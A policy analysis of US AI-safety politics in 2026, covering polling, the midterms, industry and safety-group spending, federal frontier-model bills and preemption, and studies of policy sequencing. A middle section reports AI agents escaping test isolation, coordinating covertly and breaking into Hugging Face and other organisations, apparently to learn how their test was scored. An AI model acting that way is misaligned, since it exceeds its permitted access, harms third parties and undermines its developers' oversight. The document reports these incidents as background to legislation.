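Of the three instruments, the ones that are harder to pass therefore had more public support. Binding rules were the most popular and funding was the least. The comparison is imperfect because the foundation would have supported all of NIST's work with private and philanthropic money, and many people had no opinion about the foundation.

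Republican support for an AI testing body may have grown since January 2025, when 48% of Republicans supported the law on the AI Safety Institute, compared with 63% of Democrats. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's June survey of 1,007 likely voters, about two-thirds of each party wanted to authorise a "federal AI testing office". That description may appeal to more Republicans than the name of an institute the Biden administration created.

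### Why high support had little effect

One reason is that people can support a policy in a poll without having to accept higher prices or a worse chatbot in return. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of 1,690 adults wanted companies to disclose their safety test results, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system.

Wording also affects the results. In January 2025, people preferred safety mandates to no regulation by 73% to 7%, but the pollsters had told them that the mandates would help prevent bioweapons and cyberattacks, and had described the alternative as putting all regulation on users. In June 2026, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question. A majority probably does support regulation, but its size can't be given as a single percentage.

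The issue's low salience mattered more. A voter may want the government to test AI models but choose a candidate because of rent or immigration, so a legislator who votes against testing loses nothing. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that many of almost 6,200 Americans said they were willing to vote against candidates over AI, but telling a pollster this is as easy as saying you support a rule. AI safety remained a case of what Culpepper calls "quiet politics", in which low salience favours business.

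Supporters of AI rules were also poorly organised. They had donors and experts, but no bloc of voters like the National Rifle Association's. About 300 people came to the campaign group PauseAI's largest protest so far, held in London in February 2026.

### Did AI decide votes in 2026?

Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that, in NBC News' November 2026 exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a major factor (56% in total). A separate CBS News exit poll also found that the issue was a major factor for over half of voters.

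In an NBC poll in October, only 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). This is compatible with the exit poll's 56%, because a voter can name only one top issue but can call several crucial. Even 3% was probably a rise, since data centres had hardly been an issue two years earlier. But the exit poll does not mean that 56% of voters would have switched parties over AI.

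How people voted is better evidence than either poll. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* counts 41 local ballot measures on restricting data centres, and voters sided against the industry in 40 of them. Republican politicians had begun to change position before the election. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had said that his state would be the centre of AI development, then announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. He still lost to a Democrat who called the halt a pause "in name only". In Overton's terms, unconditional support for data centres had become a political liability within about a year.

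It is less clear how much this helped Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults. Respondents who opposed a local data centre were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. The cause could run the other way, since people who already disliked President Trump may have turned against data centres because he praised them. Reason adds that Democrats who mentioned data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, perhaps because Republicans had also turned against data centres. CBS News (2026) describes the election as mainly a verdict on Trump and the economy.

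### Data centres and AI safety

The exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, so it cannot show how many voters cared about each. Some news reports describe the question as being about "AI and data centers", and others as being about data centres alone. The two concerns call for different policies. A town's ban on data centres would not make any model safer, because a developer could train the same model elsewhere, and a strict law on testing models could leave the town with the same noise and electricity prices.

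The August survey separates the concerns better because people explained their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage was the most common reason, at 28%, followed by quality of life (15%), broad distrust of AI and the industry (13%) and utility bills (10%). Some of the people who expressed distrust wanted AI to be safer before companies used it widely, but most of the stated reasons would apply to any large, noisy building that used as much water and power.

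Local harms also seem to make people more willing to act. In March 2026, the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act on them. Willingness was highest for environmental harm and lowest for human extinction.

Opposition to data centres still overlaps with concern about AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed data centres in their communities, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 57% preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no rules on AI. When the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to follow safety rules, support for the ban fell to 38%. But that alternative also included protections such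 as retraining for workers, so the safety rules may not explain the whole fall.

Politicians could therefore respond to the election by making data centres pay more for electricity and do nothing about frontier models. Supporters of safety rules have an audience they lacked in 2025, but they still have to persuade it that a model can be dangerous wherever the computers running it are located.

### Who spent what

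Leading the Future, the AI industry's main election group, is a network of super PACs, US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them. It launched in August 2025 and has raised over $140 million, much of it from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) traces the group's strategy to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. The strategy is to raise a huge sum, punish candidates who oppose the industry and reward friends in both parties.

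Two former members of Congress founded Public First to counter Leading the Future, and Anthropic gave $20 million to one of Public First's groups. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group critical of the industry, spent over $1 million against each of two members or candidates. The contest was partly between AI companies, and donors to both Public First and Leading the Future expect to profit from AI.

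Much of the money is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

Companies also lobby legislators directly, whether or not there is an election. About 3,570 registered federal lobbyists work on AI, but the count doesn't separate out those who oppose safety rules. Lobbying and election spending also overlap. Before Leading the Future launched, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs held talks with OpenAI's chief global affairs officer.

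In Brussels, companies seek influence mainly through lobbying. Verdict (2025) reports an estimate by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, that large technology companies spent over €151 million on lobbying there in 2025. The total covers all their interests, including privacy and competition law, so the share spent on AI is unknown.

### What happened to the people who wrote AI bills?

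If industry money set the limits of AI policy, the legislators who wrote AI laws should have suffered for it. Their record is mixed.

| | Bill | Election spending | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scott Wiener** | California's SB 1047 and SB 53 | Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him | Won a seat in the US House |
| **Manny Rutinel** | Colorado's AI Act | Public First supported him | Won a seat in the US House |
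| **Alex Bores** | New York's RAISE Act | Public First spent $15 million for him, Leading the Future $8 million against | Lost the Democratic primary for a US House seat |
| **Doug Fiefia** | Utah's HB 286 | – | His bill died in the state Senate |

Leading the Future can claim credit for Bores's defeat, but his supporters spent nearly twice as much as it did. Leicht points out in *The Flood* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had been the presumptive nominee from the start. Together, the two networks spent about two-fifths of their primary money on this race, and the spending may have done nothing except make Bores better known. Bores told The Intercept that it had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

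Wiener's victory is weak evidence that voters reward AI legislation, because he was already a well-known state senator in San Francisco. Rutinel's is somewhat stronger evidence, because he won a competitive district after putting his work on AI laws at the centre of his campaign, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). But he was also a Democrat in a very good year for Democrats.

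Fiefia's bill failed after the White House objected, so his case is more a test of a president's power over his own party than of the power of campaign money.

At most, these cases show that writing an AI law does not end a career and that $15 million cannot guarantee a seat.

### Why a few races cannot settle it

Simple win rates are misleading because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. Of the 48 candidates for Congress it backed, 41 (85%) won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) looked at races where money from AI and crypto super PACs could have made a difference and found that most of it went to losing candidates.

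Those losses do not show whether the money helped. In South Carolina, two committees linked to the AI industry spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The spending might have narrowed her defeat, had no effect or put voters off, and we cannot tell which from one result. It is equally unclear whether Guardrails Alliance contributed to the defeats of its two main targets, Jimmy Gomez in California and Aaron Flint in Montana.

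The most important effect of political spending may not appear in election results, because a legislator may drop a bill for fear of a costly primary. In Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, argues that Leading the Future wanted to frighten legislators away from AI safety. Leicht reports that congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take a position on AI, although he blames spending by both sides.

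A convincing test would need many close races between similar candidates, with funding that didn't depend on their chances of winning. The 2026 election had too few such races, and a national swing affected all of them.

### Companies that lobby for rules

Some AI companies want regulation, for different reasons. Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 suited both its business and its concern about safety, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart.

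Leading the Future also wants a law, but one with light national rules. The two sides disagree mainly over preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. A single set of rules would be cheaper for developers to follow and would remove state laws they dislike. Only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's June survey wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

A company may also support one rule to avoid a stricter one. After Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill on children's use of chatbots in 2025, the campaign group Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure to restore the bill's protections, and OpenAI responded with a competing measure. The two agreed on a compromise measure in January 2026, but other child safety groups complained that it would shield AI companies from liability. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then put the measure on hold and turned to the legislature,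 and OpenAI pledged $10 million to a coalition backing that effort.

In Verasight's survey, 43% thought industry-drafted rules were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. This suspicion could also become a problem for the safety side, because much of its money comes from people who work at AI companies. Leicht expects many more of them to become rich as their companies go public, and urges them to fund a wide range of separate groups so that opponents cannot attack AI safety as the cause of one small circle. He also doubts that extra money achieves much once voters care about an issue, because politicians then have to worry more about whether their position is popular.

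## Did the incidents and election of 2026 make a US federal law possible?

A US federal law on frontier models looks more achievable than it did a year ago, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and in November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Members of both parties now support bills that would let the government stop a dangerous model. But President Trump can veto any of them, and the newest ones leave out the national standard he had asked Congress for, which would override state AI laws.

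### Why preemption became the price of a federal law

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, whereas most bills need 60 votes to end debate. On 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The Senate was less united than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the Republican who led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, had agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic of the moratorium. Blackburn then backed out, and Cruz voted with almost everyone else to remove a provision that was going to lose anyway. Still, the moratorium's supporters had not found a majority for cancelling state rules without replacing them.

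Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states with AI laws it considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, and by June the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

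A president can sue states or withhold federal money from them, but he cannot repeal their laws. The order therefore also told White House advisers to recommend federal legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). The legislative framework that the White House published in March 2026 asked Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI (AP, 2026, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*). None of these requests deals with a frontier model that helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control.

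By then each side had something the other wanted. Developers and their Republican allies wanted one national standard but needed Democratic votes to get it. Supporters of safety rules wanted federal duties, but the largest developers already had to follow California's law and would have gained nothing from a federal law that only added to it. The obvious trade was federal safety duties in exchange for preemption of state laws.

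Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed such a trade on 4 June. Their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but not how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reported that licensed auditors would have checked every six months whether developers were following those plans.

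Preemption quickly became the most disputed part of the draft. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn the minimum protection states now provide into a maximum. His group ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade associations supported the draft, while the Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

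Trahan's office argued that the federal government could run audits and disclosure better than the states. This is plausible, since dozens of separate audits of the same model would waste money, and federal officials can see classified information about weapons. The critics' best argument was that states had acted while Congress had not. If the federal law was too weak, states would have to wait three years to correct it, which is a long time given how fast AI is developing.

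### AI agents that broke out of their tests

The best-known incident of 2026 was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into its systems during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, later found that they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

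On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during incorrectly configured tests, with the first break-in in April. One of the models had created a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, and OpenAI revealed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models that month.

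These incidents were far less harmful than the disasters most frontier AI bills are meant to prevent. But the developers admitted that their own models had caused them, so opponents of regulation could not simply blame a hacker.

### A voluntary accord

The first response was mild. In July, the L.A. Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) complained that people were treating the OpenAI incident as "a giant oopsie we can learn from". Some legislators wanted victims of such attacks to be able to sue. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed making developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, and Trahan has a similar bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

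On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia. According to AP, the accord is voluntary and focuses mainly on measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, but it leaves room for later regulation. Trump called for "self-policing" by the industry.

The White House has since put more pressure on the companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in October to oversee the technology, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model. Trump has therefore accepted some control over developers, as long as it comes from the White House. But the government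 cannot fine developers for breaking a voluntary accord, and a later president could abandon it without asking Congress.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a reworked version of the safety part of their June draft, on 23 July. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same compute threshold as California's SB 53, and counts the computing used to modify a model after its original training. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out duties that increase with the size of the developer. The bill's financial tests cover the previous three years.

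| | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developers** | Any company that has started training a model above the threshold | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| **Large frontier developers** | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register, publish and follow a safety plan, and hire an auditor every year |
| **Very large frontier developers** | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Have a licensed outside body assess continually whether their precautions are adequate |

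The spending test closes a gap in SB 53 and the June draft, which applied their strictest duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million. A start-up that spends $2 billion on training but earns $100 million would have been exempt from those duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would need a safety plan and a yearly audit.

The yearly auditor would check whether a developer followed its own plan. The licensed body would also judge whether the plan was good enough, a requirement California had dropped from its own legislation. But the standard for that judgment is vague. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore defend a large risk by promising a cure for cancer, and the body would have to weigh the benefits against the risk even though nobody can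 measure either well. The developer would also choose the body. The bill includes licensing rules and yearly reports to Congress on the bodies' independence to limit this conflict of interest.

Developers would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Unlike in SB 53, a loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, and so would incidents during a company's internal use. The Hugging Face attack would therefore probably have qualified. If OpenAI first had good reason to suspect its agents on 20 July, its report would have been due on 23 July, the day the bill was introduced.

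The bill's strongest power is an emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing and then go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

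An emergency order against OpenAI in July would have been harder to justify than an incident report. The Secretary would have needed to show that the agents posed a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The Secretary also serves at the president's pleasure and would never have to issue an order, so the power might go unused under a president who disliked regulation.

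The bill would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from the kind of informal pressure the White House now applies, which gives them a reason to support the bill but also gives Trump a reason not to sign it.

In exchange for these duties, states could no longer impose their own catastrophic-risk requirements on developers for disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. This restriction was aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and set rules for state purchases of AI. State attorneys general could also sue developers under the federal law, so they could enforce it if a federal administration declined to.

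Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours mandatory audits, welcomed the bill's "narrower preemption" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The preemption clause covers fewer subjects than the one in the June draft, and its wording might still let a state require developers to be able to shut a model down. But it has no expiry date, and the June version would have lapsed after three years.

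### Trahan's revision and its rivals

After the election, Trahan rewrote the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one. This approach, called floor preemption, lets stricter state laws stand. Trahan also expanded incident reporting and added disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

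Trahan may lose her Republican partner over the change. As of early December she was still talking to Rep. Jay Obernolte, but he had not put his name to the new version. In a statement his office published on the July bill, he had presented a uniform national standard as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Floor preemption would allow that patchwork to continue.

Two more proposals appeared in the first week of December. One was the SAFE AI Act, a draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three proposals. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, let the Secretary of Commerce block a release, and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect others. It would let federal officials limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities.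 The other, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require a licence for each advanced model before release. Neither bill would override stronger state laws.

Several of these provisions, such as liability for harm and a power to stop dangerous releases, resemble ones that California gave up to pass SB 53. The Democratic congressman Ted Lieu wants to revive another, the shutdown duty, through an AI Kill Switch Act. Introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, but far more politicians want a release ban now than in 2024.

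In the Senate, the Republican leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report of 11 September that the bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, developers could challenge those decisions in court, and federal law would override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

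The senators may also have different dangers in mind. Cruz wrote that he was working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, which would not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Under a duty of care, a court would have to decide after an accident whether a developer had been careful enough. The FRONTIER Act instead lists what developers must do beforehand, which is easier to check but also easier to satisfy with paperwork.

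The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

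According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents had already gotten into secured systems without permission in July. Because the definition is so close to what current systems can do, supporters see the ban as urgent, but opponents can argue that it would outlaw useful products along with dangerous ones. Sanders told the Senate that it was "insane" to keep building a technology that leading experts say people cannot control. Anyone who shares that view will find audits and incident reports inadequate, because both allow development to continue.

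### Did the incidents open a policy window?

According to Kingdon's theory of policy windows, a proposal often exists before the problem that draws attention to it. The table shows when the main proposals were made relative to the attack on Hugging Face.

| | Date | Relation to the July attack | Strongest reported power | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Obernolte-Trahan draft** | 4 June | Five weeks before | Fines of up to $1 million a day | Overrides those on AI development for three years |
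| **FRONTIER Act** | 23 July | Ten days after it ended | Emergency orders | Overrides those on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| **Senate duty-of-care draft** | Reported 11 September | After | Blocking a release | Overrides them |
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** | September | After | Permanent ban and temporary pause | – |
| **Revised FRONTIER Act** | November | After the attack and the election | Blocking a model | Overrides only weaker ones |
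| **SAFE AI Act and MONITOR Act** | Early December | After the attack and the election | Blocking a release | Leaves stronger ones in place |

The FRONTIER Act fits the theory well. Its sponsors had done most of the work before the attack, although the bill was introduced so soon afterwards that it looks like a response. The bill's text is time-stamped 10:56 a.m. on 22 July, two days after OpenAI connected the attack to its agents. According to Capitol Releases, the sponsors had spent seven weeks, the whole period between the June draft and the bill, revising the text after comments from outside groups. Trahan later used the incidents to argue for the bill, saying that Congress needed to act "before the next major incident".

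Even before the attack, Trahan told reporters on 9 June that "something needs to happen this year", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft followed a frontier safety bill in Illinois and a White House order on AI security. The draft also answered Trump's call for a national standard. State laws had therefore created pressure for a federal one before any agent was known to have broken into Hugging Face.

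The incidents probably had more effect on who was willing to support strong measures. The FRONTIER Act had five co-sponsors when Obernolte introduced it and 11 by mid-November. Within two months of the attack, Republican Senate leaders were discussing a power to block models, though Cruz had planned a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, so the Senate talks may also have begun earlier. The influence is clearest in the Sanders-Casar bill, which treats unauthorised access to secured systems as a sign of superintelligence.

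The incidents seem to have changed less about preemption. The Senate draft still overrode state laws in September, after most of the disclosures, and Trahan did not limit preemption to weaker state laws until the Democrats had won. This suggests that the incidents strengthened the case for a power to stop models, while the election let Democrats ask for that power without giving up state laws. The evidence is thin because there are only a handful of bills and Trahan had been under pressure over preemption since June.

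In the terms of the later version of Kingdon's theory, the incidents had opened the agenda window but not yet the decision window. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 4 December, AP found no clear consensus in Congress on which core ideas could be included in a final law.

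### What the election changed

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The majority chooses committee chairs and decides which bills reach the floor. Until now, Republican leaders could decline to schedule an AI safety bill they disliked. Democratic chairs will be able to hold hearings on the bills they prefer and order companies to hand over documents about safety incidents.

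More legislators interested in AI safety will also join Congress. They include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 and now wants federal safety standards with independent verification. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. The caucus plans to help write legislation and advise colleagues quickly after an AI incident, but it cannot pass a bill or send one to the floor.

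The state elections may also affect federal law. Democrats took full control of six more state governments and now hold 30 governorships. If those states pass their own frontier AI laws, developers will have to follow more sets of rules, so they will want a single national standard more and might accept stricter federal duties to get one. Democrats who want to leave every state law in place would be giving up the chance to make that trade.

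Congress has so far moved faster on related subjects than on the safety of frontier models. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. A scandal at Nvidia over sales to China has strengthened the push for tighter limits on chip exports, which leaders of both parties in the House want to add to the annual defence bill. Attaching a measure to that bill can help it become law because presidents are reluctant to veto military funding. Supporters of AI safety rules could try the same approach, but negotiators usually avoid adding anything that might delay the bill.

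### What the election did not change

Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 they need to end debate on most bills in the Senate. Four Republicans may support a narrow measure, since Hawley already supports making AI companies liable and Maloy, a Utah Republican, helped write the SAFE AI Act in the House. Democrats could also change the Senate's rules by simple majority, but this would help little if the president vetoed the bill.

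If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to defy a president of their own party. The most realistic way to pass a law before Trump's term ends in January 2029 is therefore with his agreement.

Trump might not veto a federal law. He has already signed an accord that includes a request for outside auditors, and a federal law could make that request binding. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to AP that Democrats look for ways to align their proposals with the March framework, but warned that they might then struggle to convince voters that the law addressed all their concerns. Preemption is the hardest part of that bargain because Democrats have largely stopped offering it, while Trump, who asked for it, still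 has to sign the bill.

Democrats also have to settle their own disagreements. Supporters of the Sanders-Casar bill want development to stop, while supporters of the FRONTIER Act want it to continue under inspection. They might agree on incident reporting, which appears in several proposals. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, would probably accept it as part of a first deal. He told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already agreed on disclosure, transparency and outside audits.

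Committees are a further obstacle, because each guards its right to handle bills on certain subjects. As a single bill, the June draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its authors split it up. Even the FRONTIER Act went to two. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that some future committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own influence. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

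Time is also short, because unfinished bills have to be reintroduced in January and a law takes effect in stages after a president signs it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would give large developers a year before their safety plans and audits were due. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after signing, so if Trump signed it in June 2027, most of its rules would apply from December 2028, a month after the next presidential election. The Secretary of Commerce could, however, issue emergency orders almost at once.

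## Do easy measures lead to stronger ones or take their place?

Easy measures tend to lead to stronger ones when they create organised supporters or make the next step easier. They tend to replace stronger ones when people think the easy measure has already dealt with the problem. In AI policy, disclosure laws have led to a law requiring audits, but Britain has had a safety institute for three years without passing a law on frontier models.

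### Sequencing in climate policy

Sequencing means adopting easier measures first so that they make stricter ones possible later. Much of the research on it concerns climate policy. Many economists consider a price on carbon the cheapest way to cut emissions, yet most governments began with other measures. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, found that most support for green technology came before carbon pricing. In places such as California and the EU, early support made the technology cheaper and created businesses that gained from cutting emissions. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) calls the result a "green spiral", a term from the political scientist Nina Kelsey. A growing clean energy industry backs more ambitious policy, which helps the industry grow further.

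Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018), in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, start with the stricter policy, ask what would block it, and choose today's policy to remove that obstacle. They consider four obstacles: high costs, opposition from groups that would lose, weak institutions, and the fear that other countries will benefit without doing their share.

Research grants and institutes could reduce some of the obstacles to binding AI regulation. Grants could pay for better tests, so that a later law requiring tests would cost developers less. An institute could train people to examine frontier models, and a regulator could later hire them. Institutes in several countries could agree on common tests, which would weaken the argument that one country's rules would only help its rivals. Grants and institutes would do less to reduce organised opposition, because they create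 few businesses that would profit from stricter rules.

*Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) examines the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters, and finds a consistent pattern of other climate policies preceding carbon pricing. But this doesn't prove that the earlier policies caused the later ones. Governments might start with the easy policies and turn to harder ones only when no easy ones are left.

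Early measures may also make strict ones easier to pass without making them less necessary. In *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, Luo, Peng, Meckling and colleagues compared US policies that start with subsidies and policies that start with penalties. To reach the same long-term cut in emissions, the subsidy-first path still needed penalties of about the same size later. If AI policy works similarly, governments that spent ten years on grants and voluntary testing would still need binding rules as strict as the ones they had put off.

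The first step can also fail. The Roosevelt Institute (2025), a US think tank, argues that investment in clean consumption would create good conditions for a later carbon price. Congress passed large clean energy subsidies in 2022 but cut many of them in 2025, before any national carbon price followed. Meckling and his colleagues also warn that companies may collect more public money than they need, and that early choices can lock a country into an expensive path.

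### Crowding out

Crowding out happens when a weak measure reduces support for a stronger one. Researchers tested for it in six experiments published in 2019. They asked people to imagine being policymakers and decide whether to adopt a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could either adopt the tax or do nothing. Others were also offered a "nudge", which would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. This second group could adopt both measures.

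Some later experiments instead varied whether people were asked about the tax before or after the nudge. The table shows support for the carbon tax in the main comparisons.

| | People compared | Tax alone or first | Nudge also offered or first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| **Tax described as more costly** | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| **Same costly tax, but a nudge about retirement saving** | 400 | 44% | 44% |
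| **Graduates of a public policy school** | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| **Last experiment, no extra information** | 379 | 70% | 60% |
| **Last experiment, people told the nudge would achieve little** | 390 | 70% | 72% |
| **Last experiment, people told the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes** | 382 | 70% | 73% |

The retirement nudge made no difference, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. They seem to have hoped that the green nudge would let them deal with climate change without paying for it. When the researchers dispelled that hope, or made the tax look cheaper, the effect disappeared, and about four in five people still supported the nudge. The policy graduates' result matters because over half of those surveyed had held jobs that influenced public policy.

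Other results were less clear. When the researchers repeated the first experiment with 800 people, support fell by about eight points under each of two descriptions of the tax, but either fall could have been due to chance. The decisions were also hypothetical, and a legislator who has negotiated a carbon tax for two years may be harder to distract than someone filling in a five-minute survey.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, studied a different kind of easy measure, voluntary action by companies. In experiments, they described voluntary environmental programmes to voters, environmental activists and government officials, and measured each group's demand for government regulation. Audubon, a bird conservation group, helped recruit the activists. The experiments covered six environmental issues, according to *Regulation, Public Attitudes,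 and Private Governance*. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter rules.

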